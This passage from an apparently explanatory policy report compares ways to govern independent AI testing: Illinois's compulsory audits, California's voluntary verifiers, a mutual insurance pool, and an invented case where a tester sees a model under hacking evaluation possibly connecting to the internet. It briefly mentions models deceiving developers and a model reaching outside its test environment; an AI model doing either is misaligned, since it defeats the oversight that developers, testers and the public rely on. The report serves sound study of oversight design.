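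The law also prevents auditors from checking their own work, including any process or control they materially designed for the company. If METR wrote Anthropic's threshold for hacking, the rule might bar METR from auditing whether Anthropic complied with it. The rule probably would not cover a threshold that METR helped a council write for the whole industry, because METR would not have designed it for Anthropic. A tester that wants to influence objectives and also audit against them therefore has good reason to prefer a council seat to a private arrangement with one developer.

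### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, while California leaves such audits voluntary. The Illinois requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It applies from 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says no other American AI law has such a requirement.

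Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315), the developer sets its own thresholds, as it does under California's SB 53. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material departures, but does not write the objective.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois does not license auditors or keep a register of them, so the state cannot remove one. The law instead requires that the auditor be competent, that neither side have a financial interest in the other, and that the fee not depend on the findings. Because Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire as its auditor. The audit clause does not mention parent companies, so it is unclear whether Anthropic could hire Hugging Face once Nvidia owned it.

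California will approve verifiers, but developers can choose whether to hire one. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors, who don't need state approval. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would combine the two approaches. DLA Piper reports that the bill would have the federal government license verifiers and require large developers to retain them. Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

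Unlike many testers, the Illinois auditor has a right to all the material from the developer that is reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The law thus puts a testing provider on the lowest rung. But the developer can make the auditor read everything on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

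Complying with Illinois's AI safety law protects a developer mainly from state enforcement. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For the smallest developers covered, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The Daily Herald reports that lawmakers added an amendment clarifying that private citizens cannot sue under the Act. A developer can also comply by following an equivalent, state-recognised federal rule, but that rule must also require independent audits.

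### A mutual body that pools losses

A mutual body would insure its members and set conditions for joining. Developers, cloud companies and testing firms would pay into a pool that compensates people harmed by a member's model or test. Members would have a reason to keep out a careless developer, because they would share the cost of compensation. Nuclear operators and card networks already do something similar.

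If 20 members each promised up to $250 million after a disaster, the pool could pay $5 billion. That would easily cover the break-ins of 2026, but only a tenth of a $50 billion catastrophe. A firm of Irregular's size could not promise close to $250 million, so contributions would have to depend on size. If votes also depended on size, the largest developers and cloud companies would set the entry conditions. Giving every member one vote would let small testing firms help decide what risks to take with larger members' money.

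A mutual's entry conditions could amount to a safety objective. For example, it might refuse to cover any developer that trained a Critical model without matching safeguards. If the law required developers to have cover, and only the mutual offered it, this condition would be almost as strong as a licensing requirement. If cover were voluntary, the companies that most need these conditions would stay out.

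Antitrust law also applies here. In a 1985 case about a group of office-supply shops that bought goods together and had expelled a member, the Supreme Court held that an expulsion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. A mutual whose cover every developer must have would meet that condition, so it would need to publish criteria and hold a fair hearing before expelling anyone.

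### The Saturday alarm

In the invented case, the testing firm can physically stop the test under all five designs because it runs the environment. The cloud company could also block the outgoing connection. That might be the quickest precaution, but the engineer would still need to find out what had already left the network. The designs differ more over the release and the bill.

| Design | Who can delay the release | Who pays if the alarm is false |
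|---|---|---|
| Supply contract | Only the developer | The firm, if its own contract treats the results as late |
| Joint board | Any four of the seven members | The developer |
| Tester's hold | The firm for 72 hours, then the board committee or a regulator | The developer for the delay, the firm for its extra work |
| Standards council | Nobody that weekend, unless a rule already requires a finished test | The developer |
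| Mutual body | Nobody directly, but it can withdraw cover | The pool, after the developer has paid a fixed share |

The supply contract does not help because it is triggered only when a model crosses a capability threshold, and a suspicious connection is not evidence of the model's abilities. The joint board could meet on Sunday, but the firm has no seat on it and would have to rely on the developer to pass on the message.

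The tester's hold is designed for this situation, but it expires at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, six hours before the test can finish. The developer could then release the model without the last results, unless its committee or the regulator extended the hold. A better version of the right would make a hold last until the test is complete or the committee has ruled.

A standards council could settle the matter months earlier with a rule that developers cannot release a model until its hacking test is complete. Nobody would have to argue about it on Saturday night, but the release would have to wait even if the engineer and the developer both thought the remaining tests were pointless.

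The mutual insurer could require its members to stop any test that might be connected to the internet. A developer that pressed the testing firm to continue would lose its cover, though it could still release the model unless the law required insurance. The mutual is the only one of the five designs that could compensate the developer for a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. But if it paid too much, members would have less reason to check their networks before a test.

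The state laws would do little to change what happens over the weekend. Illinois requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which means death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. The developer would not have to report a possible internet connection. A Californian IVO might have better procedures than an unapproved firm, but its designation would not let it delay a release.

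When an alarm is false, the developer should pay for the delay and the firm should pay for its own extra work, which gives the firm some reason to avoid needless alarms. Suppose each day's delay costs the developer $8 million, so waiting until midnight costs $5 million. The firm's fee is $500,000, and the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the connection is real. If the firm had to pay for the delay whenever an alarm was false, stopping the test would cost it an expected $4.5 million, nine times its fee, and it would be very tempted to assume that the traffic was only a clock.

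Stopping the test and delaying the release also need separate justifications. If a real connection would cause strangers $20 million of damage, letting the model run on would cost them an expected $2 million. That is a good reason to stop the test, since stopping costs little in itself, but it does not justify a $5 million delay, because the strangers are safe once the model has stopped. The case for the delay depends on what the last 30 hours of testing might reveal about the model, and the developer and the tester could easily disagree about how much that information is worth.
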